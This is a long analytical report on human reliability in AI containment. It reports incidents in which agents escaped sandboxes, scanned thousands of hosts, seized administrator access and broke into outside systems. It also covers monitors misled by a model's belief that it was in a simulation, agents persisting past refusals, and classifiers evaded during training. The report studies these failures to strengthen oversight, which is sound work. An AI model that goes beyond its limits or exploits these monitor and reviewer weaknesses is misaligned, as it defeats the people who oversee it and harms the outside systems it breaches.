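The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, and Blajev and Curtis later applied it to pilots. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design wasn't supposed to allow any.

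In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described a cycle that repeated over several years. Engineers found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Every safe return made it easier to accept similar or slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. They didn't think they were gambling, because their idea of what was normal had gradually changed.

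If this happened at OpenAI, we would expect the same people to have repeatedly seen and accepted similar warnings, relying on their earlier decisions each time they accepted a new warning. The decision on 27 June looks like one round of that cycle, since staff investigated a warning and judged it acceptable, and nothing obviously bad happened for a week. OpenAI also calls cheating by its models a constant problem. Staff who often saw agents cheat on tests could easily have come to see a message board as another example of the same behavior.

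On 5 July, staff treated the administrator account as a security incident, rebuilt the broken service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. If such behaviour had become normal to them, they would have restarted the service and gone back to work. The AI company's leaders also couldn't have grown used to the message board, because they didn't know it existed.

Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, explains the sequence better. An organization's divisions and reporting lines can keep information from people who need it, even though nobody is hiding anything. At OpenAI, one team knew about the internet access, on-call responders knew about the message board, and the leaders of the July response knew about the administrator account. Together, these facts suggested that agents were repeatedly getting past their limits and telling one another how, though any one of them might look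 like an isolated fault.

The on-call staff's notes from 27 June could show whether normalization also contributed. A comment such as "agents do this all the time" would support that explanation, while "they can't reach anything outside" would suggest a straightforward misjudgement.

### What hindsight changes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events and judge how likely various outcomes had been. People who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

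The missed signals in OpenAI's timeline can look easier to spot than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists them one after another, as does nearly every account, including this one, but staff saw them weeks apart and mixed with other alerts. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its on-call staff handled that summer or how many came from evaluations that turned out to be harmless.

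A fairer test is to judge each decision only by what the people making it knew:

- In May, the team knew that agents had reached the internet against the rules. Nobody had to foresee a break-in to see that this was worth reporting.
- On 27 June, the responders knew that agents were moving through the internal network, but apparently not that they had administrator access. Letting the run continue was a poor decision, though an understandable one if such alerts were common.
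- On 7 July, the leaders knew that agents had found an unknown flaw and used it to take control of a service. They had fixed that flaw, but they had little reason to assume that the same models wouldn't find another.

By this test, the strongest criticism is of the decision to resume, though the press covered the on-call decision more. Hindsight probably makes it seem more obvious than it was that agents would attack another company, but it was nearly as clear then as it is now that they had already gone beyond their limits.

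### Why these reports can't give a failure rate

These reports show how failures happen but not how often, because public reports give neither the total number of failures nor the number of chances to fail.

The count of failures is incomplete because some remain undiscovered. Anthropic found its three incidents only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look, and at least two of the victims hadn't noticed. WIRED reported that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot have disclosed similar episodes. This cluster of reports may mean that containment failed more often in 2026, or that companies began searching their records.

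METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small deployments that ran without any human's knowledge. The assessment was subject to selection because METR allowed each company to withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and to redact non-public details.

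The number of chances people had to fail is just as hard to establish. At Anthropic, a model broke into a real system in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often people made mistakes, because people configured the environments, and one wrong setting could affect thousands of runs. If a single misunderstanding caused all six of those runs, there was one human failure, which should be compared with the number of configurations that Anthropic and its partners agreed on. Anthropic hasn't published that number.

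Selection can also make people look worse than they are. Newspapers around the world reported the decision on 27 June, but even a hundred good decisions that month would have left almost no public trace.

A company could calculate a usable rate from records it already has. It would collect every alert from a given month, note whether staff stopped each run, and have someone who doesn't know the outcome re-examine a random sample of the runs staff allowed to continue.

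## Estimating reliability for monitoring, sandboxing and approval

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will fail at steps that rarely go wrong. They split a job into steps, give each step a probability of failure and combine the probabilities. The same calculation works for containment procedures, although few of the probabilities used for reactor control rooms apply.

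### How human reliability analysis works

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst draws the task as a branching tree, assigns an error probability to each step and combines the probabilities to estimate the chance that the whole task fails.

A later method, SPAR-H, is easier to apply. As Boring and Blackman explain, the analyst starts with a base error probability and multiplies it by a factor for each of eight conditions, such as stress or the time available. The reference page *SPAR-H* gives a base value of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening) and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure. The factor is above one for bad conditions and below one for some good ones.

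Suppose an engineer has to work out why a sandbox test failed, and the starting chance of error is 0.01. If time pressure multiplies that chance by 10 and stress multiplies it by 2 (both multipliers are invented), it becomes 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2, or one error in five attempts.

Judging a flag is also a kind of diagnosis, so SPAR-H's base value would imply that reviewers get 99% of flags right. That is hard to believe, because paid testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. SPAR-H is a method for trained control-room crews, who have good reason to take an alarm seriously, whereas a developer answering the 60th prompt of the day expects nothing to be wrong. Measured error rates are therefore a better starting point where they exist.

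### The correction for dependence

Multiplying two failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Two engineers who rely on the same outdated network diagram will tend to miss the same open connection. Swain and Guttmann corrected for this with five levels of dependence, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine into one formula:

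- Chance that the second check fails after the first has failed = a + (1 − a) × p

Here p is the second check's usual failure rate and a is the degree of dependence. The five levels set a at 0, 5%, 14%, 50% and 100%. At 50%, which the handbook calls high dependence, the formula becomes (1 + p) ÷ 2.

Correcting for dependence between checks matters most when failures are rare. If two checks each fail 1% of the time, both fail once in 10,000 occasions when they are independent, but about once in 200 under high dependence.

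Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these percentages and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a simplified reactor simulator, and their estimates for eight pairs of steps ranged from 20% to 100%.

That range is very uncertain too. Each of the eight estimates came from 12 to 16 students, of whom only one or two failed both steps. Every pair had at least one such double failure, so no estimate could be zero. Yang and Park also assumed that students would ordinarily fail a step once in 1,000 attempts, which seems far too low. In one pair, five students failed the earlier step and one of them also failed the later step. Yang and Park put the dependence at 20%, but it would be zero if students ordinarily failed the later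 step a fifth of the time.

### How well the predictions held up

The best-known test of these methods is the International HRA Empirical Study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its lessons in 2014. According to *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), 13 teams of analysts predicted how crews would handle simulated accidents, including a ruptured steam-generator tube and a loss of feedwater. They estimated error probabilities and named the conditions they expected to cause trouble. Fourteen crews then went through the accidents in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

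The numerical predictions were poor. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of "close to three digits" between calculated and experimental results, presumably a factor approaching 1,000. Predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another case. They also depended heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance.

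However, fourteen crews are too few to confirm that a failure probability is small. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 19%. Several failures would show that a prediction of 0.001 was badly wrong. The NRC later ran a US study to address the international study's limitations.

For containment, this kind of calculation is more useful for comparing steps than for predicting how often accidents will happen. If a base value of 0.001 could be thirty times too high or too low, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 100%.

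### Monitoring: reading, judging and acting on a flag

A flag about a real danger prevents harm only if somebody reads it in time, judges it correctly and acts on that judgement. Each probability applies only to flags that got through the step before. With illustrative values:

- Somebody reads the flag in time: 0.9
- The reader recognizes the danger: 0.7
- Somebody acts on the judgement: 0.8
- All three: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50

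Every step looks fairly reliable, yet half of the dangerous flags achieve nothing.

Each number depends on conditions that are easy to forget. A company could raise the first value to 0.99 by telling reviewers to clear the queue every hour, but they would then have less time for each flag, and the second value might fall to 0.5. The product would be 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is worse than before.

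Acting on a flag often involves more than one person. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Coordination is worth assessing separately because a reviewer may judge a flag correctly and then fail to reach the person who can stop the run. Similarly, the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026 apparently never reached its security leaders.

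The calculation also starts with a flag that has reached a person, so it leaves out whatever the monitor misses. In tests on transcripts of its own incidents, Anthropic found that one new type of monitor would have missed the case that most worried the company. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning misled the monitor. It might also mislead a human reviewer of the same transcript, though Anthropic doesn't report testing that.

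### Sandboxing: rare errors over many setups

A mistake in setting up a sandbox may be very unlikely on any one occasion and still likely to happen eventually. If each setup has a chance p of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n setups is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With SPAR-H's base value for an action:

- One setup: 0.001, or 0.1%
- 1,000 setups: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%
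- 1,000 setups, with a check that catches 90% of errors: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

These figures assume that engineers always perform the check. Remote workers in the diary study broke security rules on one occasion in 20. If engineers skipped the check that often, it would catch 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of errors, and the chance of at least one undetected error would rise to about 13%. That chance would be higher still if engineers skipped the check mostly on rushed nights, when they also make more mistakes.

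Setup errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a company creates its 1,000 sandboxes by copying ten templates, and each template has a 0.1% chance of containing an error. The chance of at least one error is about 1%, compared with about 63% if each sandbox were set up separately with the same error rate, but a single template error would affect 100 sandboxes. The expected number of faulty sandboxes is one in either case. A company with few templates has fewer things to verify, but each error it misses affects more sandboxes.

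Anthropic's incidents followed this pattern. The company found three by searching its transcripts in July 2026 and later found a fourth, from January. All four came from environments built by the same partner. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

The July search found three of the four incidents now known, which gives a rough estimate of 75% for the share of incidents a check can catch. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a whole set of transcripts from environments with internet access, so reading the other transcripts more carefully would not have found the fourth incident.

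### Approval: what a second reviewer adds

The paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, so one reviewer with the same catch rate would miss 86.4%. If a second reviewer had the same miss rate and the two reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss 0.864 × 0.864 = 74.6% of dangerous actions, and the pair would catch 25.4%. The table shows how the pair's catch rate falls as their misses become more dependent.

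| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Pair's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 25.4% |
| Low (5%) | 87.1% | 24.8% |
| Moderate (14%) | 88.3% | 23.7% |
| High (50%) | (1 + 0.864) ÷ 2 = 93.2% | 19.5% |
| Complete (100%) | 100% | 13.6% |

Two people who each miss most dangers will still miss most of them together, even if their judgments are completely independent, and a company would have to pay both of them.

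Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of the high-dependence figure, because its classifier judged the same commands as the testers. Testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those the classifier had missed. The implied dependence is 1 − 5.2 ÷ 13.6, or about 62%. With only six catches, anything from 20% to 80% is plausible, and two people may be more or less likely to miss the same commands than a person and a classifier. Still, the result comes from AI work and fits the handbook's "high" level better than its lower ones.

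The testers weren't relying on the classifier, so its influence can't explain the overlap. Hiding the first reviewer's conclusion from the second is still worthwhile, but it won't make the two reviews fully independent if both reviewers find the same commands hard to judge.

### Replacing the illustrative values

Judging a monitor's flags is a different job from answering approval prompts, but approval experiments are the closest available substitute. The most useful evidence comes from a part of Yan's study in which another 44 participants supervised the same agent with an automated reviewer. Like a monitor that raises flags for a person to judge, the reviewer let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Participants refused those seven actions 54% of the time, slightly less often than people who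 reviewed every action themselves. Knowing that a machine had singled out an action apparently didn't make them stricter.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, is a much larger but less careful source. It describes a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure, making 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 sessions. They caught 66% of threats on average. They caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, but caught the most-missed threat only 35% of the time. That threat was a familiar-looking script whose suspicious contents were visible in the log above the prompt.

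The game's players should have found threats more easily than a real reviewer would, because they knew to look for them and about a third of the commands were threats. But they also had only seconds for each decision and nothing at stake. Although 35% of players caught every threat, some did so by refusing nearly every command. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

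No study gives a value for how often staff read flags in time or act on them, so those estimates are judgements. The low value for reading is based on a backlog like the one Anthropic had with its training environments, and the high value is based on a system that pages someone immediately. The low value for acting is 30%, ten times the rate at which airline crews abandon unstable approaches, because AI staff have longer to think and can pause a run without physical danger.

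In the next table, "low" always means that people are less reliable, so the low column has the highest chance of a setup error and the greatest dependence. "Measured" values come from the same kind of AI work, and "borrowed" values come from another task or industry.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read a dangerous flag in time | 50%, judged | 80%, judged | 95%, judged |
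| They judge it correctly | 35%, scalex.dev, borrowed | 54%, Yan, borrowed | 88%, scalex.dev, borrowed |
| They act on the judgement | 30%, judged | 70%, judged | 95%, judged |
| A setup contains an error | 1%, *SPAR-H* (diagnosis), borrowed | 0.1%, *SPAR-H* (action), borrowed | 0.01%, judged |
| A check catches the error | 0%, medication double-checks in Sydney, borrowed | 33%, Douglass's simulation with nurses, borrowed | 75%, Anthropic's July search, measured |
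| One reviewer catches a dangerous action | 5%, Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts, measured | 13.6%, Anthropic, all testers, measured | 59.6%, Yan, measured |
| Dependence between two reviewers | 100%, Skitka's pairs in a flight simulator, borrowed | 50%, Swain and Guttmann, borrowed | 0%, judged |

Combining each column gives these results:

| Result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous flags that lead to action | 5% | 30% | 79% |
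| Chance of at least one undetected error in 1,000 setups | Over 99.9% | 49% | 2.5% |
| Dangerous actions that two reviewers catch | 5% | 19.5% | 84% |

The ranges are so wide that the central figures are little more than best guesses. The inputs probably get worse together, so assuming that everything goes badly at once may not be too pessimistic. On a night with too few staff, for example, people read flags late, judge them hastily and hesitate to wake a manager.

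Companies do not publish how well the human stage of monitoring performs, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* by GovAI, an AI policy research organization. GovAI recommends planting realistic attack transcripts among the others, then reporting what share of the planted transcripts are escalated once they reach reviewers and how long after an attack it is detected. Those two measurements could replace most of the guesswork in the first three rows.

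Outside evaluators could help collect them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the queues of escalated flags, and how quickly reviewers deal with them, among the things evaluators working inside a company could examine. Calculating how long flags wait in a queue should take an analyst an afternoon. Reconstructing an incident can be much more expensive. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research reconstructed what agents had done from 1.2 million messages. They planned two days on site and needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

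### Which input matters most

The table below shows how much the estimate changes when each input moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their central values.

| Procedure and result | Input changed | Result at low value | Result at high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: flags that lead to action | Reading in time | 19% | 36% |
| | Judging correctly | 20% | 49% |
| | Acting on the judgement | 13% | 41% |
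| Sandboxing: chance of an undetected error | Error rate per setup | 99.9% | 6% |
| | Share of errors that a check catches | 63% | 22% |
| Approval: dangerous actions caught by two reviewers | One reviewer's catch rate | 7% | 72% |
| | Dependence between reviewers | 13.6% | 25.4% |

How much one reviewer catches affects the reliability of approval far more than whether the reviewers are independent, so a company should find out why its first reviewer misses so much before it hires a second.

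In sandboxing, the error rate per setup matters most, partly because its range spans a factor of 100. Doubling the number of setups has nearly the same effect as doubling the error rate. A company can count its setups, but it probably doesn't know whether its engineers make a mistake once in 100 setups or once in 10,000.

In monitoring, how often people judge correctly moves the result by 30 percentage points, and how often they act on that judgement moves it by 28. The inputs are too rough for that difference to matter. If AI staff were as reluctant to stop as airline crews, acting would matter most by far. If they acted on only 3% of the dangers they recognized, at most 3% of dangerous flags would lead to action, however quickly and carefully people read them. One of the two most important inputs has no direct evidence behind it.

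### Would AI companies' own staff do better?

One objection is that none of these people resemble the staff of a leading AI company. Anthropic's testers were working on someone else's code, Yan's participants had no software background, and most of the scalex.dev players were presumably playing to pass the time. Engineers at an AI company know what a dangerous command looks like and have strong reasons to care.

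There is good evidence that expertise reduces errors. Yang and Park had data from both professional reactor operators and students, but used the students' data because the professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. In the coding experiment described earlier, advanced programmers fixed far more hidden defects than beginners. Values above the central ones are reasonable for judging flags and for familiar setups done with good tools.

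If expert reviewers judged 88% of dangerous flags correctly instead of 54%, the share leading to action would rise only from 30% to 49%. The gain is limited because expertise doesn't give people more time to read flags, and it gives them little extra authority to stop an expensive run.

Experts don't always pay attention to the right thing, either. Many developers who review code carefully still approve agents' actions without looking closely, and Wu and colleagues found that this was more common among developers who gave their agents more autonomy. Staff at AI companies are probably among the heaviest users of autonomous agents, so they may be more skilled than the average developer but check agents' actions less carefully.

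The sandbox incidents are the strongest evidence against the objection, because they involve the people the objection describes. Anthropic and its specialist partner Irregular overlooked an open internet connection for months, and the fourth incident shows that the problem went back at least to January. Both companies had the skill and motive to get it right, and there is little reason to think that more expertise on either side would have prevented a misunderstanding between them.

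Anthropic doesn't normally ask even its own engineers to approve each action in Claude Code, because auto mode is the default for all internal use. Speed is certainly one reason, and the company hasn't published a catch rate for its staff. But it would have had a stronger case for keeping approval prompts if it were confident that its engineers read every one.

### When an agent keeps trying

All of these calculations assume that dangerous cases arrive at random. But an agent that can't finish its task may try one route after another until something works. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and eventually broke into one. The runs in the four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

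An average failure rate greatly understates how likely an agent is to find a weak point if it searches for one. If 999 of a sandbox's 1,000 possible connections are closed, its configuration is 99.9% correct, but an agent that tries all of them will find the open one.

The same is true of human reviewers. Suppose an agent first proposes an obviously destructive command, the kind the game's players caught 88% of the time, and after a refusal tries a disguised one, the kind they caught 35% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.88 × 0.35 = 69%, about twice the players' average miss rate of 34%. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the agent keeps proposing alternatives when a command fails, as developers usually want it to.

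An agent gains less from repeated attempts if reviewers end the run the first time they catch one. If reviewers catch 90% of dangerous attempts but only refuse them, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they end the run at the first catch, the chance is 10%, because the agent's first attempt has to succeed.

An agent that persists can also give reviewers more chances to notice it. If it raised ten flags and each had an independent 30% chance of leading to action, the chance that at least one did would be 97%. But independence is doubtful, because a responder who has decided that strange network activity is just part of a hacking test will probably dismiss the next nine flags for the same reason.

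Some tasks are much more dangerous than others, and averages across all runs hide this. Anthropic first reported break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. When the company recreated one of the incidents as a test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An operator who mistakenly gives an agent a task it can't complete within its limits therefore faces a much higher risk than average, and may not know that anything is unusual about the run.

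## Which designs hold up when people are busy, bored or under pressure

When staff miss dangers, companies usually train them. Other designs demand less of people. Some make an unsafe step impossible, and others stop the work automatically or test whether the checks are working.

### Training and reminders

The best evidence on training comes from phishing training. Many companies send staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the signs they missed. Spotting these emails is like deciding whether to approve an agent's actions, because people must catch a few dangerous items among many harmless ones while trying to do something else.

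In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomized trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. For eight months, each employee received about one fake phishing email a month, drawn from ten designs. Four groups saw some form of training after clicking, and a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Click rates varied far more between emails. In the untrained group, fewer than 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy.

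Few people read the training material. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. Staff who had taken it in the past month fell for phishing emails about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

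Training can backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. The half who saw a training page whenever they fell for a fake email took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. When the researchers later asked people who remembered the page what they had thought of it, 40% chose "the company is protecting me from bad emails". A developer who learns in training that an automated reviewer checks every command could likewise conclude that the reviewer is protecting them.

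Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better in the same trial. Staff took 2,994 dangerous actions without a warning, 998 with a short one and 893 with a detailed one, and the difference between the short and detailed warnings was not significant. But the researchers added these warnings only to fake phishing emails, so none was a false alarm. A warning on every approval prompt would soon lose most of its effect.

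In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested which part of phishing training helps by sending three fake phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. A notice about the consequences of failing again worked at least as well as the training material, so they concluded that people benefit from the reminder rather than the lesson. The notice also contained a threat, which may explain part of its effect. Still, in interviews even the employees who fell for phishing most easily said the material taught them nothing new. Neither compulsory training for these employees nor rewards for reporting phishing had a measurable benefit.

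Engineers who don't know how to use a new verification tool need training. More training will probably do little for people who already recognize a dangerous command, though an occasional reminder will probably help slightly more.

### Barriers that don't depend on memory

A forcing function is a design that prevents someone from continuing until they have done the safe thing. Most automatic cars, for example, won't shift out of park unless the driver is pressing the brake. Similarly, software that launches evaluations could block each one until a test from inside the sandbox confirms that the internet is unreachable, so a tired engineer couldn't accidentally skip the test.

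Medicine provides good evidence of both the benefits and the dangers of software that blocks risky actions. In 2010, Brian Strom, Rita Schinnar and colleagues reported a randomized trial of prescribing software with 1,981 clinicians. For one group, the software almost completely blocked orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. These clinicians gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

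A barrier therefore needs an approved way to bypass it, which people can misuse. An AI company could reasonably let a second person authorize an exception for a single run, after which the barrier returns automatically.

**Denying network access by default** makes a forgotten setting easier to notice. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone permits it. If an engineer forgets to give an agent access it needs, the agent fails almost immediately and the engineer finds out. An agent that has access it shouldn't have, because nobody remembered to block it, may work for months without anyone noticing.

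Sandboxes are weakest where they allow exceptions. OpenAI had disabled internet access for some sandboxed tasks but let agents reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, agents used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Each exception therefore needs as much testing as the sandbox itself. Anthropic searched recent evaluations of its unreleased models and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a breach of outside systems.

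Launch software could refuse to run an agent without a working monitor, so that staff can't leave monitoring off by accident. If each team has to add monitoring itself, it can be missing without anyone having decided to leave it out. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitors covered most of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic announced in August that it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls wouldn't stop someone who deliberately turned the protections off.

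Anthropic's requirement to verify the sandbox before every evaluation will achieve little if people can reuse an earlier result. The software itself should therefore test the live environment and accept each result for one run only.

The test's main drawback is the wait. If it takes five minutes and wrongly fails 2% of the time, 1,000 runs would take about 83 hours of testing and cause 20 unnecessary delays. That is a small burden for a dangerous evaluation, but only if somebody fixes the false failures quickly. Otherwise engineers will ask for a permanent exception, and a manager with a deadline will probably grant it.

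### Fewer and more important decisions

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer things to approve. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, although this doesn't show how many dangerous steps they notice in either. An agent can also depart from its plan after approval, so a plan is more useful if an automated reviewer blocks actions outside the plan.

The 2021 phishing trial shows how screening can make a human workload manageable. Staff reported 7,191 emails that weren't part of the experiment. Software sorted them and left 689 decisions to people, or about one and a half a day at a company where 21,000 employees could send reports. They overturned the software's decision in 50 of those cases. This is a sensible division of labour, but the trial provides little evidence about how many phishing emails the software wrongly cleared, because people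 didn't examine most of the emails it cleared.

Claude Code's auto mode combines screening with fixed limits. According to Anthropic, it ignores allow rules broad enough to let an agent run almost anything, so a broad rule that a developer set earlier no longer bypasses the check. It is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. At the software company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, rarely enough that a developer might read the explanation.

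When screening software leaves some decisions to people, they may assume that it has already dealt with anything serious. The company should give them more time and information than a routine approval prompt provides, or the screening will save work without improving the decisions.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts a run even if nobody responds. Anthropic's classifier blocks the suspicious action and ends the task before it alerts anyone, so the run stays stopped if the person on call is asleep. Under OpenAI's half-hour rule, a run continues until responders pause it, and people are often reluctant to interrupt nearly finished work, as the airline pilots' record shows.

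The main drawback of automatic stops is false alarms, which become more likely the longer a run lasts. Suppose a run contains 1,000 harmless actions, and the classifier wrongly flags one action in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, it will stop 63% of harmless runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With one mistake in 100,000 actions, it will stop about 1%. A classifier accurate enough to alert a reviewer may be much too inaccurate to stop runs. The company could reserve automatic stops for a few severe signs, such as unexpected internet access, and send weaker signs to a person.

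People can also disable an automatic stop when it gets in their way. In March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett in England and stopped across a busy junction. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the crew had earlier bypassed the train's automatic protection after it applied the brakes for a missed warning. They wanted to keep going, but the bypass disabled the system that should have stopped the train at the red signal.

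The equivalent mistake at an AI company would be to restart a run with the classifier disabled because "it keeps going off". To prevent this, the launch software should require a short written explanation of what triggered the stop and what has changed since. Someone outside the team that needs the results should approve the restart. OpenAI says it is introducing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its August announcement doesn't say who those people are.

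The decision to restart testing deserves more attention than it usually gets. In July, OpenAI resumed testing after fixing only the flaws its staff knew about, and agents soon got back onto the internet. An automatic stop would not have prevented that mistake, but requiring staff to explain before restarting why the same models wouldn't find another flaw might have prevented it.

### Is this just trusting another AI?

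A company that lets an AI reviewer decide what people see and an AI monitor decide when a run stops has largely replaced its trust in people with trust in another AI system. This creates risks that human review doesn't.

A blind spot in a monitor affects every run it watches, whereas a person who misses a danger usually affects only one. The monitor may also make the same mistake as the agent, as when one accepted a model's mistaken premise that it was working in a simulation. And if the monitor's verdict affects training, a model can learn to evade detection instead of avoiding the flagged behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training so that it would not reward models for evading the classifier.

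Systems in which an AI checks every action can also differ greatly in how much protection they provide. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, hostile instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's Codex with its automated reviewer, and 19.03% without it. None succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a newer reviewer, so these results are a weak basis for ranking the two companies.

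An AI reviewer is much easier to test and repair than a tired person. A company can give it thousands of planted cases without interrupting anyone's work. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers' performance declined over long sessions, but the AI reviewer's didn't. After Apollo Research reported weaknesses in the classifier, Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. That is a large improvement, but the company has to repeat old tests after every repair because a repair can cause new misses.

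Containment should not depend on the AI reviewer alone. Blocking network access, for example, works regardless of any model's output. People still have to build and test the reviewer and check a sample of the actions it allows, but they can do this without an agent waiting for an answer.

### Independent second checks

Second checks catch less than companies might hope, because two reviewers tend to miss the same things. A company can hide the first reviewer's conclusion until the second has recorded one, and can choose the second reviewer from a team with no stake in the run.

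These measures deal with deference and conflicts of interest. They don't help when both reviewers lack the same information, so the second reviewer needs access to the full log, not just the first reviewer's notes. Checking everything twice also doubles the work, which would probably make a backlog worse.

A company can save most of that time by rechecking only a sample of the decisions that let an agent continue. If a team dismisses 45 of 50 flags in a week, a second person could re-examine nine of the 45, chosen at random, without seeing why they were dismissed. This wouldn't catch every error, but the company would soon learn whether wrong dismissals were common.

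### Planted test cases

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Many countries require this system, called threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners see threats more often, which should help them stay alert, and the airport can measure what share of the inserted threats they catch.

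In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The share of planted images that screeners caught rose over the four years. Screeners may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognize the images, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also had no comparison group working without planted images, so it can't show whether planting them improved the detection of real threats.

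Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the airport's 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their catch rate for planted images. Earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite found that about a third of planted images look unrealistic to screeners.

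An AI company could do the equivalent by placing realistic records of an agent going beyond its limits among the records that reviewers normally read. If five of the 50 records that Anthropic's researchers read each week were planted, the company would have 100 test results after 20 weeks, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

Judging individual reviewers would take far longer. Buser and colleagues calculated that a score reliable enough to have consequences for a screener requires an average of 214 planted images. If five reviewers shared the five planted records each week, each reviewer would need about four years to see that many. The results are therefore useful for finding weaknesses in the process but a poor basis for disciplining a reviewer who misses a planted record.

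Testing programmes also need someone to check that they are running. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that nearly 14% of American airports had submitted no planted-image results in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, the software didn't work with new X-ray machines, so staff had turned it off for a long time. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its results.

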